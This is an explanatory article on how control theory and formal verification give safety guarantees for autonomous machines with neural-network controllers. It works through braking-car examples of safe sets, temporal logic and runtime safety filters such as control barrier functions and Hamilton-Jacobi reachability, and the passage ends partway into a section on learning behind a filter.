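# Safety guarantees for autonomous systems with learned controllers: control theory, verification and models of human behaviour

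## What is a learning-enabled controller, and what does it mean to call one safe?

A learning-enabled controller is a control system in which at least one part, usually a neural network, got its behaviour from training data or trial and error instead of an engineer's equations. Such controllers steer cars, fly drones and guide underwater vehicles along pipelines. Calling one safe has a narrower meaning than in everyday speech, namely that the system never enters specified states, such as a collision, as long as specified conditions hold. Much of the mathematics behind such claims comes from control theory, which studies machines under feedback, and formal verification, which proves statements about every possible behaviour of a program or machine. Xiang, Musau and colleagues (2018), in *Verification for Machine Learning, Autonomy, and Neural Networks Survey*, call the trained parts "learning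 enabled components"; the shorter term is learned components.

### The control loop

Take a car on a straight road, approaching a stopped vehicle. Two numbers are enough to predict what happens next: the gap to the vehicle and the car's speed. Together they make up the state, $x$. The action, $u$, is whatever the controller can set directly, here how hard to brake. The disturbance, $d$, covers everything the model leaves out, from wind and worn brakes to plain modelling error. The dynamics, $f$, are the rule that turns these three into the next state. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, write it as

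$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, d_k)$$

where $k$ counts the controller's time steps.

A policy, $\pi$, maps the state to an action. The policy and the car form the closed loop, in which each action changes the state and the new state determines the next action. Good accuracy on a test set is therefore weak evidence that a controller is safe. When an image classifier mislabels one photo, the error doesn't affect how it labels the next, but a controller that brakes slightly late puts the car into a state that may be missing from its training data, where the next error may be larger.

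### Where the learning sits

Learning can enter this loop in four places. The most familiar is perception, the step from raw sensor data to an estimate of the state. In many self-driving systems, separate networks locate lanes, signs and pedestrians, and a planner works from the result. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes an underwater vehicle that uses neural networks to label sonar images while it follows a pipe or cable. If perception estimates a gap of 40 m when the true gap is 30 m, even a perfect policy will brake as if it had 10 m more than it does.

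Engineers can also learn the dynamics from data. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) describes a common method, which adds a learned correction $\hat f_l$ to a physics model $\hat f_n$ to give $\hat f = \hat f_n + \hat f_l$. For example, $\hat f_n$ might be the textbook braking equation and $\hat f_l$ a correction for a particular set of tyres, fitted to measurements.

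Neural networks now also use the recent movements of nearby drivers and pedestrians, along with the layout of the road, to predict where those people will go. Drgoňa, Nghiem and colleagues (2025) warn in *Safe Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Dynamics and Control* that these predictors are often vulnerable to noise, deliberate tampering with their inputs, and distribution shift (conditions that differ from the training data).

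Finally, the policy itself can be learned, either by imitating an expert or by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward. Schoellig and colleagues list the closed-loop guarantees for reinforcement learning without a model of the dynamics as "none intrinsic". Some systems merge perception and policy into one network, trained on recorded camera images and steering angles to map pixels directly to driving actions. That design has no intermediate estimate of the gap to check.

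### A car that has not crashed yet

Say the car travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h), can brake at 6 m/s², and has no room to steer around the stopped vehicle. Its stopping distance is

$$\frac{v^2}{2b} = \frac{20^2}{2 \times 6} = 33.3 \text{ m}.$$

If the car is instead 25 m away, it hasn't touched anything yet. Full braking is the best any controller, learned or otherwise, can do from there, but it only slows the car to $\sqrt{20^2 - 2 \times 6 \times 25} = 10$ m/s, so the car hits the vehicle at 36 km/h about 1.7 seconds later.

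The failure set contains the states the system must never enter. Here it is every state with a gap below zero, so for simplicity, stopping with the bumpers just touching counts as a success. The state at 25 m is outside the failure set but still unsafe. *Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024) uses the established term "inevitable collision state" for a state from which every path the vehicle could physically take ends somewhere forbidden. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) uses a more cautious criterion for one car following another. It classes a gap as "dangerous" if it is too short to rule out a rear-end collision in the worst case, even though there may be no collision if the car in front keeps moving.

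A safe set is a set of states, disjoint from the failure set, that some policy can keep the system inside for ever. Control theorists call this property controlled invariance. For the braking car, with gap $g$, the largest safe set contains every state with $g \ge v^2/2b$. During full braking, the gap and the stopping distance $v^2/2b$ both shrink at rate $v$, so their difference stays constant. If the difference starts at zero or above, it remains there until the car stops, and a stopped car can stay stopped. In general, to show that a policy keeps the system inside a set for ever, it is enough to check that its next step from every state in the set lands in the set again, without checking every future moment.

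A system is in the safe set if some policy can keep it safe, even if its own controller would not. For example, a car 100 m from an obstacle is well inside the set, but it will still crash if its controller keeps accelerating. Someone must therefore also show that the controller keeps the system inside the set, or add a safety filter, a module that changes unsafe actions at runtime.

It is easy to find some safe set, since a parked robot in a static room never hits anything, but hard to find one large enough to be useful. Hsu and colleagues recall prototype self-driving cars that could not find a safe way to merge onto a moderately busy highway and took the off-ramp instead.

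### For every disturbance, or with high probability

The 33.3 m figure assumed brakes that deliver exactly 6 m/s². Suppose rain and wear can take off up to 1 m/s². A robust guarantee has to hold for every disturbance within an assumed bound $D$:

$$x_k \notin F \quad \text{for all } k \ge 0 \text{ and all } d_0, d_1, \ldots \in D$$

where $F$ is the failure set. The controller must then plan for 5 m/s², and the required distance grows to 40 m. Delay is expensive too. *Implicit Definitions with Differential Equations for KeYmaera X (System Description)* (2022), a paper about a theorem prover for machines that mix software and physics, gives a distance condition for a robot that might accelerate through its whole reaction time before it brakes. With an acceleration of 2 m/s² and a reaction time of half a second, its formula puts the required distance to a stationary obstacle at 47 m, even with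 the full 6 m/s² of braking.

A safety guarantee depends heavily on the choice of $D$. Hsu and colleagues point out that some bound always fits any recorded behaviour, because in the extreme case the disturbance can determine the next state entirely. A model with that bound is never wrong, but it can't be used to prove anything useful. Tighter bounds give the system more freedom to move. In *Prediction-Based Reachability for Collision Avoidance in Autonomous Driving* (2020), the region a robot car must avoid is largest when the human driver nearby might do anything physically possible, and it shrinks when a prediction narrows the options. If the driver then does something outside the prediction, the guarantee no longer applies.

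A probabilistic guarantee replaces the bound with a distribution of disturbances and tolerates a small failure probability $\delta$:

$$P(x_k \notin F \ \text{for all } k \ge 0) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

If the brakes deliver less than 5 m/s² on one approach in a thousand, the guarantee for the 40 m rule has $\delta = 0.001$. It then allows a thousand crashes in a million approaches, even if every assumption holds. Hsu and colleagues think this kind of guarantee suits a robot vacuum cleaner better than a car, because a statistical assessment can miss the rare, extreme events that matter most in driving.

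Some methods bound the probability of failure at each time step rather than over the whole run. At ten steps a second, a risk of 0.001 per step gives a 45% chance of at least one failure within a minute, if failures at different steps are independent.

Robust guarantees are stronger than probabilistic ones as long as the bound they assume holds, but that bound usually comes from measurement. If nothing physical prevents the brakes from delivering 4.9 m/s², then the claim that they never deliver less than 5 m/s² is a probabilistic claim that omits its $\delta$.

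### Safe is not the same as stable

Much of classical control theory is about stability, which concerns where a system ends up. A resting point is asymptotically stable if a system that starts close to it stays close and converges to it over time. The standard proof uses a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that falls along every path until the system comes to rest.

A controller meant to stop the car 5 m behind the stopped vehicle can be stable but unsafe. In the equations, the gap might shrink to −1 m before settling at 5 m, which means the car would have hit the vehicle. A controller that keeps the car rolling back and forth between 40 m and 60 m forever is safe but not stable. The two properties hold together in one useful case, when every path from some region converges to the resting point without leaving the region, and the region contains no failure states. The region is then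 a safe set. Lyapunov functions and the analogous functions for safety are both called certificates.

### The conditions attached to a guarantee

A safety guarantee establishes that a particular system avoids a particular class of failures under particular conditions. Hsu and colleagues make this point in response to the common complaint that rigorous guarantees chase an impossible "absolute safety". The car industry calls the specified conditions the operational design domain. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) repeats the definition from the engineering body SAE: the operating conditions under which a driving system is "specifically designed to function", including geography, weather, time of day and road features.

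Regulators have adopted the idea. A UN forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reported that March that the draft required manufacturers to describe the domain, including road types, speed limits, lighting and other road users. Guidance from the University of York adds that the vehicle must detect when the conditions no longer hold, and then reach a safe state or hand control back to a driver.

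For the braking car, the list might read: straight level road, dry or wet but not icy, speed up to 20 m/s, stationary obstacles only, and a sensor that detects them from at least 50 m. Each entry has to match an assumption in the mathematics. "Not icy" corresponds to the assumption that braking never falls below 5 m/s², and somebody has to check that this holds whenever the road isn't icy. The international standard in iTeh Standards' *Road Vehicles* treats the domain of a level 5 car, the top of SAE's automation scale, as unlimited. A proof about such a car could not assume any limits on its operating conditions.

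### Writing the requirement down

"Don't crash" is simple enough to state as a failure set. Requirements about order and timing need a language, and temporal logic provides one. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, trace linear temporal logic to Amir Pnueli's work of 1977. It takes statements that are true or false at each moment and adds operators: G for "always", F for "eventually", X for "at the next moment" and U for "until". Here is a requirement for the car:

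$$\mathbf{G}(\text{obstacle} \rightarrow \mathbf{F}\ \text{stopped})$$

In words, the formula is "At all times, if there is an obstacle ahead, then eventually the car is stopped." A crash that leaves the car stopped also satisfies this, so the formula needs a second clause, $\mathbf{G}\,\neg\text{collision}$, "never a collision". The original formula also sets no deadline, so a car that stops days later would satisfy it.

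Signal temporal logic, which Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced in 2004, works with measured quantities and real time:

$$\mathbf{G}_{[0,10]}(g \ge 5)$$

The formula "at every moment of the next ten seconds, the gap is at least 5 metres" also yields a number, its robustness, which measures by how much a run satisfies or violates it. *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (Sadigh, 2017) gives the rules for computing it: "always" takes the minimum over time, "eventually" takes the maximum, and "and" takes the smaller of its two parts. Here the robustness is the smallest value of $g - 5$ during the ten seconds, where $g$ is the gap in metres. Full braking from 40 m leaves the car 6.7 m short of the vehicle, so the robustness is +1.7. Full braking from 35 m leaves it 1.7 m short, so the robustness is −3.3 and the run violates the requirement, even though the car doesn't crash.

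If an engineer joins this formula to one about speed with an "and", the margin becomes the smaller of a value in metres and a value in metres per second. The engineer's choice of units can then change which part counts as the weakest.

### Testing, falsification and proof

A test runs the system in one situation and records what happens. If a thousand randomly drawn approaches all end without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3%, provided future approaches come from the same distribution as the tested ones.

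Falsification is a search for a failing case. In the competition that Khandait (2025) describes in *ARCH-COMP 2025*, entrants receive executable models with temporal-logic requirements and search for starting conditions and inputs that violate the requirements. Their tools typically run a simulation, compute the robustness margin, move towards inputs that make it smaller, and stop once it turns negative. On the 5-metre requirement, a search over starting gaps would move down from 60 m and find violations just below 38.3 m. If a network ignores obstacles only in one narrow kind of lighting, the margin cannot guide the search because it does not shrink gradually as the inputs approach that lighting. Manganaris and colleagues stress that failing to find a violation does not guarantee correctness.

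A proof covers every behaviour of the model. The argument about full braking, for example, covered all speeds and gaps without simulation. No proof that short exists for a typical network with a camera attached. Xiang and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect anyone ever to verify every part of an autonomous system, and think the task is far harder than proving a processor with billions of transistors correct. One response is to combine methods. In *ScenicProver*, Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025) studied an automatic emergency braking system. They took the manufacturers' guarantees for the sensors as given and concentrated their tests on the uncertain conditions. This gave stronger probabilistic guarantees than testing the whole system as one block with the same amount of computation.

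### Where the programme came from

The main ideas behind safe learning-enabled control predate deep learning. Rufus Isaacs studied pursuit and evasion as mathematical games at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s and 60s, and keeping a system safe against a worst-case disturbance is still a game of that type. In the 1960s Alonzo Church posed the problem of automatically constructing a circuit from a logical requirement. Control engineers had long fitted models to data, but deep learning made the fitted components larger and opaque. Schoellig and colleagues counted 182 papers in the decade from 2016 in a series of sessions on learning-based control at the field's main conference.

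Sadigh's Berkeley dissertation added models of human behaviour to the research programme. Planners for autonomous cars at the time tended to treat other drivers as bounded disturbances, or to assume they would hold their speed, so their cars waited for everyone else to pass. Sadigh wrote that "humans are not simply a disturbance that needs to be avoided". Half of the dissertation models drivers as people who pursue goals and react to what the car does. The other half constructs controllers from temporal-logic requirements, and includes a method for handing control to the human when no controller can meet those requirements.

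## How can a learned controller be kept from causing a failure while it runs?

The usual answer is a safety filter, which sits between the learned policy and the machine. At every time step the policy proposes an action, and the filter lets it through or changes it. Hsu and colleagues divide a filter into a monitor, a fallback policy and an intervention rule. The monitor checks whether the proposed action could lead to a failure. The fallback policy is a manoeuvre that engineers already trust, such as braking to a stop. If an action fails the check, the intervention rule determines what replaces it. Some filters switch to the fallback, while others search for the closest action that passes.

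### The Simplex architecture

The simplest method is to switch to a backup controller, a design engineers call the Simplex architecture, which is one form of run time assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a primary controller that runs the machine without having been fully verified, and a simpler backup controller that runs alongside it. When a monitor predicts a safety violation, decision logic hands control to the backup.

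The primary controller can also be a person. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic ground collision avoidance system, less than two years in service, rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system predicts the path the aircraft would take during that one recovery manoeuvre, and triggers the manoeuvre when the predicted path, plus a buffer, meets the terrain.

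The requirements for this system rank preventing collisions last, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. One pilot said during development that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off. In a 1995 study, pilots flew toward the ground and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort. Those flights led to the rule that an intervention with less than 1.5 seconds to spare doesn't count as a nuisance. Every safety filter has some version of this problem, because intervening too early gets in the way of the task.

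### Why the learned policy needs no proof of its own

Suppose $\Omega$ is a safe set and the fallback policy keeps the system inside it. The filter lets an action $u$ through only if the next state $f(x,u,d)$ lies in $\Omega$ for every disturbance $d$ within the bound $D$. Otherwise it applies the fallback. Either way the next state is in $\Omega$, so a system that starts in $\Omega$ stays there.

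The proof does not depend on the policy, so it holds whether the proposed action comes from a huge neural network or a random number generator. Hobbs and colleagues point out that checking safety therefore gets no harder as the primary controller grows more complex, and that nobody has to repeat the check after changing that controller. For the same reason, engineers can train a policy on real hardware behind a filter.

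The safety guarantee no longer depends on the learned controller, but the model $f$, the disturbance bound, the state estimate, the fallback and the filter's software must all be right. If the sensors overestimate the gap, the filter can approve actions that cause a crash. Hobbs and colleagues also warn against using a filter as a substitute for some confidence in the primary controller.

The remaining task is to check many times a second whether the next state is in a safe set. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the largest safe set in advance, control barrier functions use a formula for a safe set, and predictive filters simulate the fallback at every step.

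### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

This method treats safety as a game between the controller and the worst disturbance, the type of game that Isaacs studied. It starts from a margin function $\ell(x)$, which is negative inside the failure set and zero or positive outside. For the car approaching a stopped vehicle, the gap itself will do. The discrete Isaacs recursion then works backwards from a final step $H$:

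$$V_k(x) = \min\Big\{\ell(x),\ \max_{u \in U}\ \min_{d \in D}\ V_{k+1}\big(f(x,u,d)\big)\Big\}, \qquad V_H(x) = \ell(x)$$

$V_k(x)$ is the smallest margin that will occur between step $k$ and step $H$, if the controller does as well as possible against the worst disturbance. The formula is easiest to read from the inside out:

- The inner minimum over $d$ assumes the worst disturbance for a given action. It sits inside the maximum, so the disturbance can depend on the action, which is the cautious assumption.
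- The maximum over $u$ picks the action with the best worst case.
- The outer minimum compares that future margin with the margin now, because a good margin later can't undo a crash now.

In the car example, suppose the gap is 40 m, the speed is 20 m/s, the brakes deliver between 5 and 6 m/s², and each time step is one second. With no look-ahead, the value is the current gap, 40 m. One step of look-ahead gives 22.5 m, the gap after a second of full braking at 5 m/s², the worst case. The next three steps give 10 m, 2.5 m and 0 m. The value then stays at zero because the car has stopped. A converged value of zero means that the starting state is exactly on the edge of the safe set, which agrees with the 40 m stopping distance at 5 m/s².

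Once the recursion has converged to a function $V$, the states with $V(x) \ge 0$ form the largest safe set. No policy can guarantee safety from anywhere outside it. The recursion also yields the best fallback, $\pi^*$, which applies the action with the largest worst-case value at the next step. The filter follows directly:

$$\phi(x) = \begin{cases} \pi_{\text{task}}(x) & \text{if } \min_{d \in D} V\big(f(x,\pi_{\text{task}}(x),d)\big) \ge 0 \\ \pi^*(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

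Here $\pi_{\text{task}}$ is the learned policy. Hsu and colleagues call this filter least restrictive because it overrides only actions that could take the system out of the largest safe set at the next step.

A filter that leaves the policy alone until the last moment makes the ride rough. Suppose the filter assumes the brakes can deliver 5 m/s², they actually deliver 6, and the policy always proposes to hold its speed. At the 40 m boundary the filter brakes fully. Because the car slows faster than assumed, it gains a little margin, and after about half a second it has enough to travel at constant speed for a tenth of a second. Then the filter brakes fully again. Engineers call this repeated switching chattering, and Hobbs and colleagues list worn actuators and unhappy passengers among its effects.

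The other problem is the size of the computation. The standard numerical method stores $V$ at every point of a grid over the state space. With 100 grid points per variable, each added variable multiplies the number of stored values by 100. The car's gap and speed need 10,000 values, four variables need 100 million, and six need a trillion, which is about 4 terabytes at four bytes each. Two cars, each described by a position in the plane, a heading and a speed, need eight variables.

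Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at six continuous state variables. Tonkens and Herbert (2022), in *Refining Control Barrier Functions through Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, also give six and identify memory, more than processing power, as the obstacle. The limit is approximate, and Knoedler, So and colleagues (2025), in *Safety on the Fly*, put it below five. Researchers have exceeded it by training neural networks to approximate $V$, but the approximation then has to be checked.

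### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function, $h$, replaces the grid with a formula. It is zero or positive on a safe set and negative outside it, and it has to satisfy a condition on how fast it can fall:

$$\max_{u \in U}\ \nabla h(x) \cdot f_c(x,u) \ \ge\ -\alpha\, h(x) \qquad \text{for every } x \text{ with } h(x) \ge 0$$

Here $f_c$ gives the system's motion in continuous time, so the left-hand side is the highest rate of change of $h$, written $\dot h$, that any available control input can achieve. The constant $\alpha > 0$ sets how fast $h$ may fall. Far inside the safe set $h$ may fall quickly, but the permitted rate shrinks as $h$ does and reaches zero at $h = 0$. The general definition allows any increasing function of $h$ that passes through zero in place of $\alpha h$.

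The filter then looks for the action closest to the policy's proposal that respects this limit. For many machines the action enters the dynamics linearly, as $f_c(x,u) = p(x) + q(x)u$, and the search becomes a quadratic program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly and reliably:

$$\phi(x) = \arg\min_{u \in U}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|u - \pi_{\text{task}}(x)\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla h(x) \cdot \big(p(x) + q(x)u\big) + \alpha\, h(x) \ge 0$$

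For the braking car, let $g$ be the gap, $v$ the speed, $u$ the acceleration and $b = 6$ m/s² the braking limit, with brakes that work exactly as specified. A suitable barrier function is the gap minus the stopping distance:

$$h = g - \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

The gap shrinks at rate $v$ and the speed changes at rate $u$, so $\dot h = -v - vu/b$. Requiring $\dot h \ge -\alpha h$ and solving for $u$ gives

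$$u \le b\left(\frac{\alpha h}{v} - 1\right)$$

At 40 m and 20 m/s, $h$ is 6.67 m. With $\alpha = 1$ per second, the acceleration limit is $6 \times (6.67/20 - 1) = -4$ m/s², so the car must brake at 4 m/s² or harder. With $\alpha = 3$ per second, the limit is $6 \times (20/20 - 1) = 0$, so the car can't speed up but doesn't have to brake yet.

If the policy holds its speed at 20 m/s, the filter begins to brake at a gap of $33.3 + 20/\alpha$ metres, which is 53 m for $\alpha = 1$ and 40 m for $\alpha = 3$. With a larger $\alpha$, the filter brakes later and harder, and as $\alpha$ grows it approaches the last-moment switch at 33.3 m. In theory every value of $\alpha$ is safe, because they all require full braking at $h = 0$. But a real controller acts at intervals, so Hsu and colleagues require $\alpha$ to be smaller than one divided by the time step. At ten steps a second, $\alpha$ must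 stay below 10.

The hard part is finding $h$. The gap alone won't work, because its rate of change is $-v$ however hard the car is braking at that instant. The two-second rule, $h = g - 2v$, also fails. At 40 m and 20 m/s this $h$ is zero, and the condition requires braking at 10 m/s², which is more than the car can manage. The quadratic program then has no solution, even though the car could easily stop. Above 24 m/s the problem is worse, because the rule classes some states as safe when a crash is already inevitable. At 30 m/s it requires a gap of only 60 m, but the car needs 75 m to stop.

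Tonkens and Herbert call such a function a candidate and repair it by starting the Hamilton-Jacobi recursion from it instead of from the margin function. Each round gives a function at least as safe as the one before, and the functions converge to a valid barrier function. The recursion still runs on a grid, so the repair is also limited to about six variables. The car's $h$ needed no repair because, for perfect brakes, the gap minus the stopping distance is exactly the Hamilton-Jacobi value.

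### Predictive filters

A predictive filter requires only a small part of the safe set to be known in advance. The simplest kind is model predictive shielding. At each step, the filter simulates taking the proposed action once and then following the fallback. It accepts the action if the simulated path avoids the failure set and reaches a terminal safe set within a fixed number of steps. The fallback can keep the system in this terminal set forever. For the car, the terminal set contains the states where it is stopped with a gap of zero or more.

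Suppose the filter runs ten times a second, the brakes deliver exactly 6 m/s², and the policy proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s². If the car is travelling at 20 m/s and is 40 m from the stopped vehicle, accelerating for one step and then braking fully would stop it 4 m short, so the filter accepts the proposal. At 35 m, the same plan would need 1 m more than is available, so the filter brakes immediately and the car stops 1.7 m short.

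The system stays safe from one step to the next because the filter accepts an action only after checking the fallback plan from the state that follows. Each accepted action therefore comes with a new checked plan, and if a proposed action fails the check, the filter continues with the old plan. This works as long as the system starts with a checked plan.

The terminal set allows a finite simulation to guarantee safety for all later time. Suppose a car is 30 m from an obstacle and moving at 20 m/s, which is already too close to stop. A two-second simulation of full braking shows no collision, because it ends with the car 2 m from the obstacle. But the car is still moving at 8 m/s and needs another 5.3 m to stop. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so its terminal set might be a circle that it can fly indefinitely. A spacecraft's terminal set might be a set of safe orbits.

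Which actions the filter allows depends heavily on the fallback. If the fallback can only brake, the filter will reject actions that would have been safe with a swerve. Hobbs and colleagues point out that an untrusted black box, including a neural network, can propose the fallback plans, because the filter checks each plan before relying on it and can keep to the last good plan if a new one fails the check.

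So far the simulation has assumed a perfect model. When the model has bounded error, the filter replaces the single simulated path with a tube, the sequence of reachable sets that contains every path the system could take under the assumed disturbances. The whole tube has to avoid the failure set and end inside the terminal set. If the car is 40 m from the vehicle and brakes at between 5 and 6 m/s², it could stop anywhere from 6.7 m short of the vehicle to just touching it, so the braking plan passes with no margin.

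More complex filters optimise the plan instead of using a fixed fallback. They search for a sequence of actions whose first action is as close as possible to the policy's proposal. To allow for the tube, they enlarge the obstacles, shrink the terminal set and reserve some control authority. If the machine can drift up to half a metre from its plan, the filter extends every obstacle by half a metre in every direction. Hsu and colleagues note that this optimisation can require a lot of computation for systems with many variables and complicated constraints.

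### Choosing between them

| | Hamilton-Jacobi switch | Control barrier function | Predictive filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| How restrictive | Least possible for the assumed disturbances | Depends on how large a safe set $h$ describes, and on $\alpha$ | Depends on the fallback, terminal set and horizon |
| Computation | Very heavy beforehand, light at runtime | Light at runtime once $h$ is known | A simulation or an optimisation at every step |
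| Chattering | Yes, at the boundary | Little, since braking builds up gradually | Yes if it switches, less if it optimises |
| Needed beforehand | A model and disturbance bound, with about six variables at most | A valid $h$ that respects the machine's limits | A model, a terminal safe set and usually a fallback |

A predictive filter is also the easiest to adapt. If a new obstacle appears, the filter only has to include it in the next simulation, while a stored value function may need recomputing.

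Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, tested several intervention rules on the same value function, computed on a grid of about 5.6 million points. They simulated a blimp with four state variables flying through a field of spheres, with a planner that ignored the spheres. The switching filter was the fastest to compute, but its control was abrupt and used a lot of energy. The blimp also clipped the obstacles slightly, because the finite grid and time step made the filter switch a moment late. With a filter that used the value function as a barrier function, the blimp moved more smoothly and never touched an obstacle, but the filter took more computing time.

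Borquez and colleagues then ran the filters on a small wheeled robot and made the switching versions act at a value of 0.05 instead of zero. That margin prevented collisions, though the experiment assumed perfect knowledge of the robot's position. They recommend the barrier-style filter with a large value of the constant that corresponds to $\alpha$. With a small value, the blimp took a long, winding route to its goal.

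Their combination has a problem when a vehicle heads straight for the middle of an obstacle. Swerving left and swerving right are then equally good, so the value function has a kink, where the gradient that a barrier-style filter needs doesn't exist. Taking the gradient from one side solved the problem in their example, but they leave the general theory to future work.

### One theorem for all of them

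Hsu and colleagues prove what they call a universal safety filter theorem, which covers all of these designs. It needs two properties:

1. If the monitor accepts an action, then the system isn't in a failure state now, and after the action the fallback can keep it safe for ever, whatever the disturbance within the bound.
2. Whenever the fallback's own action would pass the monitor, the action that the filter actually applies passes too.

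If the monitor accepts the fallback's action in the starting state, the filtered system never enters the failure set, whatever the task policy. The filter might never use the fallback; it only has to keep it available.

The Hamilton-Jacobi switch, the barrier-function filter and the predictive filter with tubes are all special cases. The barrier-function filter's implicit fallback is the action that raises $h$ as fast as possible. Another special case is the rule that a robot in an unmapped building accepts only actions after which it can still stop inside the space it has already seen to be free. The same rule would limit a car that can see 50 m ahead and brake at 6 m/s² to about 24 m/s.

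The fallback must also pass the monitor again at the next step, which the two properties do not strictly guarantee. In the standard designs it does pass, because the safe sets and terminal sets are built to ensure it. But a monitor that sometimes rejects a good fallback, for instance because a solver ran out of time, needs an explicit rule for that case, such as continuing with the last checked plan.

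The theorem is mainly useful as a checklist. It doesn't supply a monitor, and it doesn't guarantee that the machine gets anything done.

### Filters for uncertain systems

Robust versions of these filters need the worst disturbance over a whole trajectory, which is usually too hard to compute in real time. Knoedler and colleagues approximate it by sampling. At every control step, their filter simulates a fallback controller under random disturbance sequences and uses the worst constraint violation as a barrier function in the usual quadratic program. The filter needs no advance training, so engineers can change the model or the disturbance bound without having to retrain it.

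The simulation has to run long enough. On a simulated Segway, a horizon of 5 seconds made the filter overestimate the safe set and fail, while 10 seconds was enough.

They also tested the method on a simulated one-fifth-scale racing car, adding each barrier function to the same kind of planner:

| Controller | Collisions per lap | Crash rate |
|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 4.53 | 0.80 |
| With a handcrafted barrier function | 1.38 | 0.15 |
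| With a simulated fallback, no disturbances | 1.23 | 0.12 |
| With a simulated fallback and sampled disturbances | 1.13 | 0.09 |

Using any barrier function produced most of the improvement. Sampling the disturbances reduced the crash rate by only another three percentage points, and a 9% crash rate is far from a guarantee of safety.

The difference was much clearer on a real quadcopter, which the filter modelled crudely as a point that accelerates on command. With 64 sampled disturbances and a 5-second horizon, the filter ran at 100 Hz on a laptop. It kept the quadcopter clear of an obstacle on all six test trajectories, while the version without sampled disturbances collided on every one. That version could avoid the obstacle with a small enough $\alpha$, but the right value is hard to know in advance. With sampled disturbances, every value tested was safe. The choice of $\alpha$ is therefore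 only a matter of driving style if the model is good, because a small $\alpha$ also compensates for some of the error in a poor model.

A different approach changes the disturbance bound itself. Most robust filters limit how large the disturbance can be at each moment and assume that it can stay at that limit for ever. So, Yu and Fan (2026), in *LEAP-CBF*, limit its total effort over time instead. For each state they define

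$$J(x) = \inf_{d(\cdot)} \int_0^T c(d_t)\, dt$$

where $c$ is the cost of a disturbance and $T$ is the moment of failure while the fallback is in control. $J(x)$ is therefore the least total effort that could push the system into failure. The filter chooses a budget and switches to the fallback once $J$ falls to that level. As long as the disturbances never use up the budget, the system stays safe.

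For the braking car, a permanent loss of 1 m/s² of braking raised the stopping distance from 33.3 m to 40 m. If disturbances can instead be arbitrarily strong but cancel only 1 m/s of braking in total, the worst case is losing all of it at the start. The car then stops as if it had been travelling at 21 m/s, in 36.8 m. The filter can therefore tolerate a brief, strong disturbance without planning for a permanent one. However, a disturbance that keeps recurring will eventually exceed any fixed total, so the guarantee suits short encounters better than long journeys.

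In one simulation, So and colleagues compared their filter with Hamilton-Jacobi filters designed for several limits on the momentary disturbance. A robot with a top speed of 0.6 m/s had to cross a crowd of five agents that moved at 0.9 m/s and sometimes lurched towards it. The Hamilton-Jacobi filters designed for small limits allowed too many collisions, and those designed for large limits stopped the robot from making progress. The new filter achieved a better combination of safety and completed crossings than any of them. It also had the best results on hardware, where a four-legged robot walked between waypoints while a drone repeatedly turned towards it. In all of these tests the filter used a learned approximation of $J$, but the proofs cover only the exact function.

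### Filters for policies with several plans

Most predictive filters are designed to stay close to a single plan from the policy. Many learned policies produce several plans, each with a probability, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right. If the filter follows only the most likely plan and that route is blocked, the car stops safely in front of the obstacle but never reaches its destination.

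Jun and Joa (2026), in *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies*, have the filter compare its trajectory with all the plans at once. The policy's output is a mixture of $M$ bell-shaped distributions over trajectories, and the filter looks for the trajectory $x$ that minimises

$$-\log \sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m\, \mathcal{N}(x;\, \mu_m, \Sigma_m)$$

while avoiding obstacles and respecting the vehicle's limits. Each $\mu_m$ is one plan, $w_m$ is its weight, and $\Sigma_m$ describes how far a trajectory can stray from it before the score drops. If the favourite plan is blocked, a trajectory near a less likely plan can score better, and the car changes course without a separate rule for switching.

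The tests of the new filter used 100 simulated parking scenarios with four possible parking spots. In half of them, a wall blocked the plans that the policy initially favoured. With a two-second horizon, the new filter reached a spot in 99 scenarios. A filter that followed only the most likely plan succeeded in 50, all of them without the wall. Filtering all four plans separately and picking the best result succeeded in 17. The new filter took about 80 milliseconds per step, within the simulation's 100-millisecond time step. Filtering the plans separately took 237 to 351 milliseconds.

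None of the three filters caused a collision, so collision counts alone would have ranked them equal. Jun and Joa also say that their filter does not guarantee recursive feasibility, so finding a solution at one step doesn't ensure there is one at the next. It lacks the terminal safe set that other predictive filters use to carry safety forward. The absence of collisions is therefore a test result rather than a guarantee, and even if the 100 scenarios were independent random draws, it would only rule out a collision rate above about 3%.

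## Can a controller learn behind a safety filter without losing performance?

A safety filter can protect a machine while its policy is still learning. It also changes what the policy learns from, because the machine sometimes takes a different action from the one the policy proposed. A 2025 theorem shows that this doesn't have to reduce performance, contrary to what many researchers have assumed. The result requires a perfect filter that stays in place throughout training.

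Reinforcement learning is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. The policy finds out which actions are bad mostly by taking them.

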